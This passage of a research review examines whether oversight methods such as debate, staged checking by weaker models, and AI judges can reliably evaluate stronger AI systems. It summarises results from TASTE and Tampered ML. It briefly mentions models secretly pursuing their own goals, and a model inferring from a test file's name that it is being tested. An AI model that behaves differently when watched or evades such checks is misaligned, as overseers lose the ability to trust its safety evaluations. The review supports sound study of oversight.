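At a gap of 400 points, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of succeeding in debate and between a 9.4% and 13.5% chance in the other three games, one of which involved finding a flaw deliberately hidden in code. These estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The chances fall further as the system being overseen gets stronger.

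Debate looked better than the alternatives partly because judges did no worse when the debaters were stronger. But Recchia and colleagues note that the questions didn't get harder as the debaters got stronger. In real use, people give stronger systems harder questions. More capable judges may also have been right more often because they already knew the answers, as Bowman and colleagues' participants knew some of theirs.

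### Disputed judgements and shared errors

The Lojban dispute ended with a question that a dictionary could answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that many important disputes don't end this way. They discuss plans to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI systems is safe. This research might involve deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts disagree about questions like this, and nobody can look up the answer.

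Medicine has similar questions. Suppose a debate about whether an 85-year-old should have an operation narrows to how much weight to give a trial in which no patient was over 70. The patient's family may find it useful to know that the decision depends on this smaller question. But surgeons could still disagree about it, and the family would be no better able to settle it than the original question. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking a problem into parts is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research.

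Their other objection concerns putting the parts back together. Ten studies that all rely on the same unproven assumption may be worth little more than one, just as Goldman's second expert adds nothing by echoing the first. If each study doubles the odds that a new system is safe, a judge who starts at even odds and treats the studies as independent will put the probability at 99.9%, when it should be closer to 67%. The judge could be far too confident even if every study is sound on its own. Debate settles one claim at a time, so the judge doesn't learn from it how much the claims depend on one another.

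AI systems make this problem worse because agents built on the same model share its training and are likely to share its mistakes. Shared mistakes could also undermine debate more directly. If the critic is a copy of the model that gave the answer and has the same false belief, it may not object.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than those in human work. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Models may also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think of. For example, an agent that tests whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals might name its test file "scheming_test.py", and the model could infer from the name that it was being tested.

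This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies most strongly where nobody finds a mistake in time. In most sciences, later work exposes many wrong results, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Most questions that lay users ask have lower stakes, and many depend on facts that somebody can check.

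### Whether models can replace expert judges

If some questions will always require judgement, AI models might learn to judge them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' preference between two proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues first had to find proposals on which researchers agreed. Researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about substance, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussion, barely above chance. It rose to 68% for judgements that researchers still felt strongly about afterwards. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these was 77%.

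The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would give an average score of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so even this result isn't clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The test measured only whether the models agreed with researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could also have scored badly. The test shows that these models couldn't stand in for the experts, but not that the models had worse judgement.

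Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Tampered ML* by creating the errors themselves. They reconstructed experiment plans from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with a small change that introduced a flaw. Models then had to choose the sounder of the two. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. That is well short of reliable, but the test is imperfect, since human reviewers judged only about 86% of a sample of the pairs valid.

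The models often changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two plans. A lay user can make the same swap without understanding either plan, and should give little weight to a verdict that changes with the order. A verdict that stays the same can still be wrong for a reason the user won't see, because the models also tended to prefer flawed plans that looked more specific, transparent or conventional than the sound ones.
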